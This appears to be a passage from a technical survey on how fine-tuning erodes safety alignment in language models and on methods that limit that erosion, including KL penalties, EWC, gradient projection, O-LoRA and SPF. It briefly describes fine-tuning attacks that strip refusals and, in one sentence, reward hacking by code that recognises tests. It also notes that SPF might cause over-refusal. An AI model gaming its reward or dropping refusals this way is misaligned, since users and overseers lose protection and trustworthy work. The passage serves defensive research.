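By initial orthogonality, −tg has almost no component in the sensitive subspace. By curvature coupling, ½t²Hg contributes at least ½γt² there, once F has weighted it by sensitivity. The alignment loss is half the square of that weighted distance, so it is at least

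½ (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 2⁴ = 16. The distance moved into the subspace grows as t² because the path starts with no velocity in that direction and then curves into it, and the loss grows as the square of that distance.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows how the training path bends. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −x + cxy, the alignment loss is ½λy², and both weights start at zero. The first step changes only x, so the alignment loss stays at zero. But once x is above zero, the fine-tuning loss has a slope of cx in the y direction, so training starts to change y too. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about −½ct², so the alignment loss is about λc²t⁴/8. With λ = 100 and c = 0.2, that loss is about 0.00005 at t = 0.1 and 0.0008 at t = 0.2.

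#### What the law assumes

In the argument, training moves continuously along the exact gradient, whereas real training takes finite steps on small batches and usually rescales those steps. The argument also requires that the loss surface is smooth and that the weights stay close to the aligned model. The aligned model is also assumed to be perfect, giving each ideal answer exactly the right probability, though Springer and colleagues show that a weaker local condition would be enough. The sensitive subspace can rotate during training, but not fast enough to cancel the bending.

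Even then, the proof has a gap, because approximating the alignment loss by a quadratic leaves an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. The fourth-power law follows only if this error is negligible, as it is in the two-weight example, where the alignment loss is exactly quadratic. Any initial overlap between the gradient and the subspace must also be tiny, or it will dominate the early loss. With a substantial overlap, the loss grows as t² from the start, so doubling the time multiplies it by only 4.

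#### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues estimated F for each part of two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, from 100 safe answers. The eigenvalues fell off sharply, as they must if sensitivity is low-rank. Some of that drop was inevitable, because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues in the 4,096-dimensional compressed space they used.

They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW in the compressed space, where ΔW is the change in the weights. A judge rated responses to the 520 AdvBench requests on a scale from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the average ratings for five of the datasets.

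| Training data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | Llama, LoRA | Llama, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school maths examples | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 examples of bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| 100 harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

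When all the weights were trainable, the overlap score mostly separated the harmless datasets from the damaging ones, but it failed for 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data. Under LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest this may be because LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original F doesn't capture.

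None of this tests the fourth-power law. The overlap score uses the weight change after training, so a high score could come from a path that bent into the subspace or from one that headed there directly. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ, which would take too much computation, or track how the loss grew over time. They also overstate their results by calling degradation unavoidable, since Llama's rating was 1.11 before LoRA training on summaries or maths and 1.10 after. If the mechanism is real, methods that identify sensitive directions once at the start and block them might not be blocking the right ones later in training.

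### Suppressed or erased?

A model that stops refusing may still be able to tell which requests are harmful. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call a drop in performance "spurious forgetting" when the underlying knowledge survives.

They repeated the "absolutely obedient agent" attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the share of AdvBench requests it refused fell from 100% to 0%. They then fine-tuned the attacked model on ten harmful requests paired with refusals written by the original model, and the refusal rate rose to about 99%. Ten examples are very unlikely to have retaught the model what counts as harmful. However, this rate covers only harmful requests, so it can't by itself rule out that the model had learned to refuse almost everything.

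A second experiment avoids this problem. Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with six facts, including a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of them and taught it to answer questions about the same people. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 others. Accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

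To find out whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers briefly retrained each checkpoint on questions about half of the first group and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained none of the test answers, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% for the checkpoint from step 150, and to 96% even for the one from the end of training. The model still had almost all the facts but had stopped giving them when asked.

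Later training can bring back a suppressed ability without anyone intending it. On a sequence of eight real tasks, Zheng and colleagues saw accuracy on earlier tasks fall, occasionally to zero, and then recover during training on other tasks. A low score after one round of training is therefore weak evidence that the ability is permanently lost.

### Where the accounts disagree

| | Elasticity | Rebound and driving forces | Curvature |
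|---|---|---|---|
| Where behaviour goes | Towards pre-training | Away from narrow answers and towards the new data | Away from the aligned model, with no set destination |
| What makes drift worse | More pre-training data for each alignment example | Uniform refusals, or new data that resemble non-aligned answers | Sharper sensitive directions and stronger bending |
| Early growth | Fast, then slower (in experiments) | Slow if the model is nearly certain, then faster | Slow, then as the fourth power of time |

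The direction of drift is evidence against elasticity as a complete explanation. In experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, training on code lowered the attack success rate whenever it came last, whereas refusals should keep weakening if new data simply returned models to pre-training. The force theory is consistent with this result because the driving force can point either way. Improvements are harder to explain under the curvature account, which assumes that the aligned model is already perfect, since about half of the measurements Elcock and colleagues made after SFT went up.

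Huang and colleagues tested elasticity directly by looking for traces of earlier training. They took Gemma-2-2B models whose safety had returned to its original level after safety training and then reversal, and measured the average log-probability per token of the safe answers from the first stage. It was −1.15 after 128 steps of safety training and −1.04 after 1,024, compared with −1.38 for the model before any safety training. The reversed models still gave the safe answers a higher probability than the original model did, which may be why such models relearn safe behaviour faster.

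The result shows that a pull towards pre-training is not the only cause, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The original model had been through neither stage, and training on unsafe answers to the same prompts may also have made the safe answers more likely, because both kinds of answer are about the same subject. Models with more safety training probably also needed more reverse training.

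The experiment with varied refusals also favours the force theory. All four sets answered the same requests, so a theory based on the number of examples would predict equal losses. But elasticity depends on the volume of text, and a stock sentence is much shorter than an ordinary refusal. The fairest comparison is therefore between the set with one stock sentence and the set with ten, because their refusals are about equal in length.

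Zheng and colleagues' results do not fit well with either the elasticity or the curvature explanation. Ten examples removed the refusals and ten restored them, although elasticity implies that restoring them should be harder, because it moves the model away from pre-training. In the experiment with invented people, the first 150 steps on the new questions changed the weights in nearly the same space as the original question training had, which is the opposite of the initial orthogonality that the curvature explanation assumes. The two tasks had the same format, so this finding may not apply to less similar data, but much fine-tuning data, like alignment data, consists of questions and answers.

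Only the force theory applies unchanged to every round of a stream. Its formula holds for a small step from any starting weights, so it is also compatible with the order effects that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found. The elasticity theorem doesn't account for order, and the fourth-power law covers only a model that starts at its aligned optimum, which is no longer true after one round of drift. The force theory is this general partly because it is an exact decomposition of a gradient step. It can't predict the drift from a particular dataset until someone can estimate the kernel.

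Existing measurements of drift over time are a poor test of the fourth-power law, because they start too late. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths, each doubling of the number of epochs multiplied the rise in its attack success rate by 1.3 or 1.6, far below the factor of 16 that a fourth-power law would give. But they took their first measurement after hundreds of updates, and the law describes the log-probability of good answers, not the attack success rate.

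A direct test would measure that log-probability after 1, 2, 4 and 8 small updates at a constant learning rate. If the loss grew 16-fold each time the number of updates doubled, curvature would be the likely cause. Fourfold growth would suggest that the updates overlapped with the sensitive directions from the start, and twofold growth would mean that the aligned model had not been at an optimum.

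## How do methods that hold a model close to a fixed reference work?

A developer can try to limit drift, whatever its cause, by adding a term to the training loss that grows as the model moves away from a fixed reference. The reference may be the aligned model's outputs, its weights or an outside judge's standard. So far, the same kind of penalty has halved drift in one study and hardly changed it in another.

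### Penalising changes in the outputs

KL-penalised SFT uses a frozen reference model and minimises

L(θ) = L_SFT(θ) + β · average over prompts x of KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ).

Here π_θ(·|x) is the model's probability distribution over answers to x, and π_ref(·|x) is the reference model's. Setting β = 0 gives plain SFT, and a larger β penalizes departures from the reference more heavily.

The method preserves alignment only if the developer still wants the reference model's behaviour and the prompts bring it out. The prompts normally come from the new dataset, so during training on maths, the penalty compares the model's answers to maths problems with the reference model's. If a change in the weights affects refusals, the penalty restrains it only to the extent that it also changes the maths answers.

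The penalty also has no effect on the first update, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero while the model and the reference are identical. After a small change Δθ in the weights, the divergence is about ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix calculated on the new prompts. The penalty's gradient therefore grows only as the model moves away from the reference.

Elcock and colleagues tried three values of β on two 3-billion-parameter models. The table covers 112 measurements at each setting and uses the same 5-point criterion as their main experiment.

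| β | Mean drift (points) | Shifted | Equivalent | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The strongest penalty halved the mean drift, but the weakest cut it by only 9% and did not reduce the number of shifted measurements. Because the KL divergence penalty applies to good and bad changes alike, it also removed some beneficial changes, and it preserves the reference model's faults.

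### Penalising changes in important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies the penalty to the weights instead:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)².

θ* is a saved copy of the weights and λ sets the strength. F_i, the diagonal entry for weight i in the Fisher information matrix, is the average of (∂ log p(y|x)/∂θ_i)² over examples of the behaviour to be preserved. If the derivative is typically 3 for one weight and 0.1 for another, their Fisher values are 9 and 0.01, and moving the first weight costs 900 times as much as moving the second by the same amount. The proximal term in Lisa, a method that also retrains on alignment data, does without these values and treats all weights alike.

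A developer needs examples of the old behaviour to calculate the Fisher values, but can delete the examples afterwards. Fisher values calculated from harmful requests and refusals protect refusals, while those calculated from the last fine-tuning dataset protect what the model learned from that dataset. The method also depends on the saved weights and the Fisher values remaining a good guide to the protected behaviour as training continues.

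EWC also ignores how weights act together, since it uses only the diagonal of F. Suppose a behaviour depends on the difference between two weights, a − b, and each weight has a Fisher value of 1. Raising both weights by 1 leaves the behaviour unchanged, while raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 changes the difference by 2, yet EWC applies the same penalty, λ, to both changes.

Experiments on a small image classifier suggest that this kind of distance predicts forgetting poorly. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the classifier in many ways and measured how much it forgot of an earlier task. Fisher-weighted movement of the weights explained 58% of the variation in forgetting, even though the Fisher values came from the earlier task's data. KL divergence between the classifier's outputs on the new task before and after training explained 96%.

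### Why the results conflict

Bach and colleagues tested both penalties in their four-round sequence. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over the rounds.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |

The KL penalty barely helped any model. EWC more than halved the rate for Qwen2.5 but did little for the other two. Bach and colleagues write that EWC made LLaMA less safe, but the rate rose only on HarmBench, from 27.8% to 31.0%, an increase smaller than the standard deviation of 6.7 points.

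A weak penalty is one possible explanation. Bach and colleagues do not report their KL coefficient, but the 9% reduction for Qwen2.5 and 1% for LLaMA are consistent with a small one, since Elcock and colleagues got a 9% reduction in drift at β = 0.05. The penalty had no apparent effect on LLaMA, which after the medical round answered 15.1% of the school maths questions correctly with the penalty and 15.0% without it.

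After the medical round, Qwen2.5 scored 70.8% on maths with the penalty and 55.3% without it, so the penalty was strong enough to preserve an earlier skill, though it didn't preserve refusals. This suggests that the prompts contributed to the loss of refusals, since a weak penalty can't be the whole explanation. Bach and colleagues don't specify which dataset they used to calculate the divergence, but if it was the current one, few of the prompts would have called for a refusal.

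The prompts alone don't explain the conflict either, because Elcock and colleagues also used training prompts and still found that drift fell. But their figure averages drift over many behaviours, most of them unrelated to refusal, so a penalty could halve it and leave refusals poorly protected.

The training methods also differed. Elcock and colleagues trained all the weights on one dataset, while Bach and colleagues used LoRA on four datasets in a row, with a learning rate five to ten times as high. Larger steps take a model further before the penalty builds up. LoRA could also interfere with EWC. One of its two added matrices normally starts at zero, which makes the gradient for the other matrix zero. If the Fisher values were calculated at that point, every number in the other matrix would therefore look unimportant. Bach and colleagues don't say when or on what data they calculated their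 Fisher values.

A third study shows that the same KL coefficient can have very different effects on different datasets. In *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a coefficient of 0.2, which is within the range that Elcock and colleagues tried. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on iGSM, a set of artificial maths problems whose solutions have an unusual format. Despite the penalty, the model's average score on six tests of general ability fell from 57.1% to 11.9%, and it scored 60.6% on the new task, compared with 100% after plain SFT. With the same coefficient and an instruction-following dataset, the general score fell only to 52.2%.

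The penalty on LLaMA was probably too weak for the learning rate and the data, and the penalty on Qwen2.5 was probably calculated on the wrong prompts. One could test this by training a single model at several values of β, calculating the divergence on the new dataset in half the runs and on harmful requests in the other half.

The order of the datasets may matter more than either penalty. When Bach and colleagues put the medical data before the maths, LLaMA's rate with the KL penalty was 11.0% instead of 43.6%. They give no figure for plain fine-tuning in that order, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

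### Why reinforcement learning stays closer without a penalty

RLVR caused less drift than SFT in the experiments by Elcock and colleagues, but their RLVR runs also had a small KL penalty and fewer updates. Shenfeld and colleagues removed the penalty. They used each method to train dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with varied training settings, on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use. They then compared the best trade-offs each method reached between accuracy on the new task and scores on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same new-task accuracy, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their benchmark scores, while the SFT models lost much more.

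Reinforcement learning can keep a model close to the original because it is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just written. Suppose a model answers a question with A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time, both correct, and gives a wrong answer, C, the other 50%. If training keeps only the correct answers and fits the model to them, it will give A 80% of the time and B 20%. The KL divergence from the original model is then log 2, or 0.69. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no model that is always correct can have a smaller divergence. An SFT dataset might contain only answer B. A model that learned it perfectly would also always be correct, but its divergence would be log 10, or 2.3. In the maths and chemistry experiments, the SFT answers came from other models (DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o), so they could easily have been unlike anything Qwen would have written.

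Two further experiments support this explanation. On the chemistry questions, reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers preserved old abilities about as well as the full version, whereas a method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers preserved them about as poorly as SFT. The advantage therefore comes from using the model's own answers rather than from learning what to avoid. In the image classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's outputs, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Developers might get much of the benefit with SFT by choosing training answers that the model was already fairly likely to give.

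#### What could make it fail

The full theorem covers repeated updates. It assumes that each update fits the correct answers almost exactly and that the set of models training can reach has a particular geometry. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't satisfy the second assumption. In the example, ordinary gradient steps also strengthen A faster than B because the model samples A more often, so the model could end up giving only A. Its divergence would then be 0.92, which is above the minimum but well below 2.3.

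A task that the model can hardly do is a more serious problem, because even the closest solution may be far from the reference. If a fraction s of the reference model's answers is correct, a model that always answers correctly must diverge from it by at least −log s. That minimum is 0.69 when half the answers are correct and 6.9 when one in a thousand is.

The reward can also be wrong. Training favours ways of scoring well that require little change to the model, and the one that requires the least may be a cheat, such as writing code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem. Elcock and colleagues cite earlier studies in which exploitable rewards led to sycophancy, deception and broader misalignment.

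It is also unclear whether the result extends to refusals. The six benchmarks included one for truthfulness but none for harmful requests, and forgetting predicted attack success rates poorly in the sequence by Bach and colleagues. Divergence on the new task was also a weaker predictor of forgetting in language models, where it explained 71% of the variation, than in the classifier.

### Anchored Learning

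Wang and colleagues argue that a fixed reference becomes a worse guide as a model learns, because the task loss and the penalty keep pulling in opposite directions. Their method, Anchored Learning, replaces the fixed reference with one that moves in steps. It starts with ordinary SFT on the new dataset and freezes the resulting model, p_sft. Then it goes back to the original model and trains it towards a series of intermediate targets, or anchors:

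q_t = (1 − α) p_t + α p_sft,

where p_t is the current model and α is between 0 and 1. The model trains to imitate q_t on the new dataset, and the result becomes p_{t+1}. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues averaged the models' raw token scores instead of their probabilities, with α = 0.5 and five anchors.

They prove that each target is close to the current model, since KL(q_t ‖ p_t) ≤ α KL(p_sft ‖ p_t). This limits each step but not the total distance. If the model imitates every anchor perfectly, then after t steps

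p_t = (1 − α)ᵗ p_base + [1 − (1 − α)ᵗ] p_sft.

With α = 0.5, five steps leave 3% of the original model and 97% of the SFT model in the mixture, so in theory Anchored Learning ends up almost exactly where plain SFT does. However, the two methods' results for Qwen2.5-3B on iGSM, in per cent, are very different.

| Method | New task | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.4 | 57.1 |
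| Plain SFT | 100 | 1.7 |
| SFT at a tenth of the learning rate | 93.0 | 49.6 |
| Anchored Learning | 93.6 | 53.3 |

The theory can't explain this gap because it describes only the outputs on the new dataset. The general abilities must have survived because of the path the weights took, or because the imitation was imperfect. Lowering the learning rate recovered 48 of the 52 points that Anchored Learning saved, and did so with less computation, since Anchored Learning takes 1.5 to 2 times as much as plain SFT. Wang and colleagues did not test refusals.

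### Feedback from a fixed scorer

*Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues, 2026) describes AWARE, a method that uses a second language model as a scorer instead of using a reference model. The scorer rates each answer from 0 to 1 for safety or truthfulness. The aim is to minimise the task loss while keeping the average of (1 − score) below a limit. The scorer and its instructions must stay fixed.

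For each training prompt, the model writes four answers and the scorer rates them. The update then mixes two gradients:

(1 − g) · (SFT gradient) + λ g · (gradient that favours the answers with above-average scores).

The gate g depends on the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the four scores. It should be large when the scores are low or inconsistent and close to zero when they are all high, which makes the update plain SFT. The published formula is g = (1 − γe^(−σ))(1 − μ^ρ), with γ = 3 and ρ = 2, limited to the range 0 to 1. Bhatt and colleagues can't have used this formula, because it always gives zero and their plots show gates well above zero. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5, so the first factor is always negative. Replacing γe^(−σ) with e^(−γσ) would fit their description better.

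The second gradient depends on how the four answers differ in quality, so it vanishes if all four are equally bad. For prompts with consistently low scores, AWARE therefore replaces the training answer with a refusal. This rule accounts for about half of the benefit. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on Alpaca with 10% harmful examples mixed in, its attack success rate was 92.5% with plain SFT, 65.2% with AWARE without the refusal rule, and 33.7% with AWARE including the rule. Stricter thresholds for the rule cut the rate to 5.8% but made the model's ordinary answers much worse.

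Bhatt and colleagues also compared AWARE with a method that keeps each answer close to that of an aligned reference model, most strongly in tokens two to five. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Harmful examples in the data | Plain SFT | Reference model | AWARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 | 18.5 | 22.3 |
| 10% | 92.5 | 52.3 | 34.3 |
| 40% | 96.5 | 68.3 | 34.9 |

The reference model gave slightly better protection than AWARE when the data were harmless, as they usually are in a stream of ordinary updates, but the answers to ordinary prompts were worse. AWARE was far better when the data were harmful.

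The method's success on harmless data is surprising, since safe answers should score highly and close the gate. This may be because safe but vague answers score only 0.7 to 0.9 under the scoring instructions. Those scores would leave the gate partly open, so the model would keep learning from its own answers, as in reinforcement learning.

The scorer doesn't have to be very accurate. The main scorer, a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, recognised only 72.4% of unsafe examples in a separate test. Using a much weaker scorer raised the attack success rate by less than 4 points. Bhatt and colleagues attribute this to averaging over four answers, but averaging can't correct a mistake the scorer makes on all of them.

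### Keeping or updating the reference over many rounds

Suppose a single number describes a model's position, with the aligned model at 0, and every new dataset would take the model to 1 if there were no penalty. Each round then minimises

½(θ − 1)² + ½β(θ − r)²,

where r is the reference. With β = 1 and r fixed at 0, every round ends at 0.5, however many there are. If the developer replaces the reference with the latest model after each round, the rounds end at 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.94 and 0.97. The penalty makes each step smaller, but the drift still accumulates. Real datasets push in different directions and may partly cancel, but nothing in an updated reference brings the model back.

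In KL-penalised SFT, a fixed reference limits both drift and learning. The reference model wasn't trained on data from earlier rounds of fine-tuning, so a strong penalty can hold back new skills or undo them. The reference also becomes the wrong target if the developer's standards change.

Under the curvature explanation, EWC's Fisher values can go out of date if a developer calculates them only once, at the aligned model. Recalculating them after each round keeps them current, but the new values protect only the refusals that are left. The developer can instead keep a separate penalty for every past model, but this makes the weights harder to move with each round.

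Even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning tends towards a solution close to the model it started from. When training runs in rounds, that starting model changes each round and may already have drifted. A KL penalty against the original aligned model would give every round the same reference.

Anchored Learning needs a new SFT model for each dataset, because a permanent one would keep pulling the model towards the first task. Wang and colleagues tested it over three rounds of training: iGSM, then medical calculations, then instructions. At the end, the model still solved 70.0% of the iGSM problems, compared with 33.0% after SFT at a low learning rate. But its general score was slightly lower, at 51.8% against 52.3%, although they state that Anchored Learning was better on both kinds of measure. Over the three rounds, it was better than low-learning-rate SFT at retaining newly learned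 tasks, but not at retaining the abilities the model started with.

A fixed scorer is the only one of these references that can identify bad behaviour in the starting model. Bhatt and colleagues began some runs with a deliberately unsafe model, and AWARE made it much safer, while the method based on a reference model had little success. AWARE could in principle correct drift from earlier rounds, but only where the new prompts reveal it. If those prompts are all maths problems, for example, the scorer has no refusals to judge. Any bad behaviour the scorer can't detect will also go undetected in every round. Updating the scorer might fix this, but if the new scorer is derived from the model being trained, its standard can drift too.

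## Can drift be avoided by limiting which updates and examples a model learns from?

Developers can prevent some drift by blocking the weight changes that would weaken refusals, or by leaving out the examples that do the most damage. Bach and colleagues tested one method of each kind in their four-round sequence, and both cut the average attack success rate by about half or more. Neither method needs stored alignment data or a task that recurs in the stream. But nobody fully understands why they work, and the test sequence was short.

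### Removing part of an update

Orthogonal projection removes the part of a gradient that would affect a protected behaviour. Suppose a model has only two weights. The gradient of the loss is g = (1, −2) on the new task and s = (3, 4) on a set of refusals. With a learning rate of 0.1, plain training changes the weights by −0.1g = (−0.1, 0.2). To a first approximation, the refusal loss then changes by 3 × (−0.1) + 4 × 0.2 = +0.5, so the model gets worse at refusing. Projection takes three steps:

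1. Divide s by its length, 5, to get the protected direction u = (0.6, 0.8).
2. Measure how much of g lies along u, which is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.
3. Subtract that part from g, which leaves g′ = g + u = (1.6, −1.2).

The weights now change by (−0.16, 0.12), so the refusal loss changes by 3 × (−0.16) + 4 × 0.12 = 0. The loss on the new task still falls by 0.4, compared with 0.5 under plain training.

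To protect several directions, the program subtracts the part of g along each of them:

g′ = g − U(Uᵀg),

where the columns of U are the protected directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, prove that this is the best available direction in a local sense. Of all the directions that leave the protected losses unchanged to first order, it lowers the new loss fastest.

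The result holds for a small step that follows the projected gradient exactly. But many training programs use the optimiser AdamW, which rescales each weight's step separately. Its first update moves every weight by about the same amount, in a direction that depends only on the sign of that weight's gradient entry. In the example, g and g′ have the same signs, so AdamW would take the same first step with or without the projection. Later steps would differ, but they wouldn't be exactly at right angles to the protected direction either.

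### Giving each task its own directions

O-LoRA (orthogonal low-rank adaptation) applies this idea to LoRA without storing any old data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, give each task its own pair of thin matrices and freeze the pairs from earlier tasks. Let C_t be the matrix in the pair for task t whose columns are the directions in which that task can change a layer's output. Training adds a penalty to the loss,

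λ Σ ‖C_iᵀC_t‖²,

where the sum runs over all earlier tasks i. It is zero when the new columns are at right angles to all the old ones. The method assumes that the directions an earlier task used are also the ones in which later changes would harm it.

In the longest test, Wang, Chen and colleagues trained T5-large, an older Google model, on 15 text classification tasks in a row. Average accuracy at the end was 1.6% when all the tasks shared one LoRA pair, 61.2% when each task had its own pair without the penalty, and 69.6% with O-LoRA. Most of the gain therefore came from freezing the old pairs rather than from keeping the directions separate.

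They did not test refusals, and O-LoRA may not protect them, because its penalty covers only what the model has learned since the stream began. Alignment training came earlier and left no matrix C to protect, so the penalty does nothing in the first round.

Even so, when Bach and colleagues ran O-LoRA on their four datasets, it roughly halved the average attack success rate for LLaMA-3.1-8B and reduced it slightly more for the two Qwen models. The method did worse at its original purpose, as Qwen2.5 finished with 40.4% on school maths, compared with 64.5% under plain fine-tuning.

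O-LoRA may have protected refusals partly by making the model learn less, but that can't be the only reason. With O-LoRA, Qwen2.5 scored only 56.6% on maths straight after the maths round, about ten points below plain fine-tuning. But Qwen3 learned maths as well with O-LoRA as without it, and still refused more often with it.

### Are there separate directions for safety?

An obvious extension would be to treat alignment training as the first task and protect the directions in which it moved the weights. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether those directions are specific to safety. For five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the base weights from the aligned weights and extracted the main directions of the difference. After fine-tuning the aligned models on 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, they removed the part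 of the weight update that lay along those directions.

When Ponkshe and colleagues removed directions from an update, harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. Removing the alignment directions reduced maths accuracy more than removing random ones, for a similar drop in harmfulness. In another test, they kept only the part of an update along the alignment directions. This made maths training more effective than keeping a random part of the same size, but it also made harmful training more effective. They conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect, whether good or bad.

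This is strong evidence against finding protected directions by subtracting one set of weights from another, but weaker evidence against projecting gradients, because Ponkshe and colleagues edited each update once, after training. A model trained with projected gradients can learn the task in the directions that remain.

### Finding protected directions from gradients

Sun and colleagues wanted to protect a model's general abilities while it learned to be safer, rather than preserve its refusals while it learned other things. They calculated the directions from gradients on a small set of reference examples, with up to 200 each for helpfulness and truthfulness. They recalculated the two directions every 30 steps during SFT and every 5 during DPO.

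Plain SFT on safety data lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on SimpleQA, a set of very hard factual questions, from 3.3% to 0.8%. With projection, the model scored 3.6%, but training took 61% longer and the model's score for resisting harmful requests was slightly lower than with plain SFT (87.4 compared with 90.5). The same procedure could preserve the model's refusals during training on maths if the reference examples were refusals.

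AlignGuard-LoRA uses penalties instead of an exact projection. In *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) calculate a Fisher information matrix F and treat its leading eigenvectors as the directions critical to alignment. They split each LoRA update into a part along these directions and a remainder, penalise each, and add a third penalty for overlap between them. The penalty on the first part weights movement by F, much as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does.

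The weak point is Das and colleagues' formula for F, which uses the loss on the task and so identifies the directions that matter for the task, not necessarily those that matter for refusals. They checked the directions on DriftCheck, their set of 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful one-line prompts, and found that even small changes along them reduced refusals. In the best case, they report 50% less drift than with standard fine-tuning, at similar task scores. They apparently calculate the directions only once.

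Zhang and colleagues' method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), needs only one stored example, a question about bypassing safety checks paired with a refusal. At every training step, SPF calculates one gradient on a batch of new data and another on the stored example. If the inner product of the two is zero or positive, the new data don't conflict with the refusal, and training uses the new gradient unchanged. If it is negative, SPF finds about ten main directions of the stored example's gradient in each weight matrix and removes the part of the new gradient that lies along them.

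One example may be enough because refusals have a lot in common. The main gradient directions from a single example overlapped by more than 80% with those from a full batch. In Llama-3.1-8B, ten directions accounted for 85% of the squared size of the safety gradient, compared with 45% for the maths gradient and 35% for the code gradient.

The table shows attack success rates in per cent before training and after five epochs with SPF.

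| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.9 | 24.0 | 12.4 |
| School maths | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Database code | 0.0 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

Plain SFT on the harmful examples raised the rates for all three models above 95%. SPF kept the rates almost unchanged from their starting values, and accuracy on maths and code stayed within half a point of plain SFT. In SPF runs of up to 20 epochs, the rates moved towards zero. In one comparison, SPF training took 28% longer than plain SFT.

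The results on maths and code are better than projection alone should produce, because a method that only blocks damage would have left Mistral near 23.6%. This is probably because SPF applies updates that happen to strengthen refusals in full, but removes the conflicting part of updates that would weaken them, so the model gradually becomes more cautious. That could also make it refuse harmless requests that look suspicious. Zhang and colleagues measured usefulness with the new task and two exam-style benchmarks, which would not reveal such refusals.

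### Do protected directions go out of date?

Springer and colleagues object that projection protects a model only temporarily. If training bends towards the sensitive directions, as their curvature explanation implies, the developer has to keep recalculating which directions to protect.

Their theorem doesn't quite establish this, because it describes ordinary training in which only the first gradient avoids the sensitive directions. If a program projects every gradient away from a fixed protected direction and takes plain gradient steps, the weights can't move along that direction, even if the path would otherwise bend toward it.

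The directions that affect alignment can still change during training, though. Suppose a model has weights x and y, both starting at zero, and an alignment loss of 50(y − 0.1x²)². At the start only y matters, so the developer protects it by blocking updates to y. Training on the new task then increases x. Since y stays at zero, the alignment loss is 0.5x⁴, which is 0.03 at x = 0.5 and 0.5 at x = 1. To avoid this loss, y has to rise slightly as x grows, and recalculating the protected direction during training would allow that.

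Some methods never recalculate the directions they rely on. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) describes one for guard models, which classify requests as harmful or harmless. The method finds the directions that separate the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, then keeps the same directions throughout fine-tuning.

Sun and colleagues compared fixed and recalculated directions while training Qwen2.5-7B with DPO. In the table, StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, and MMLU is a broad exam-style benchmark. Higher scores are better throughout.

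| Protected directions | SimpleQA | MMLU | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.33 | 73.50 | 44.83 |
| None | 1.57 | 73.43 | 63.60 |
| Fixed at the start | 1.50 | 74.93 | 65.07 |
| Recalculated every 10 steps | 2.91 | 72.93 | 65.04 |
| Recalculated every 5 steps | 3.35 | 72.79 | 72.64 |
| Recalculated every 2 steps | 3.49 | 72.36 | 80.59 |

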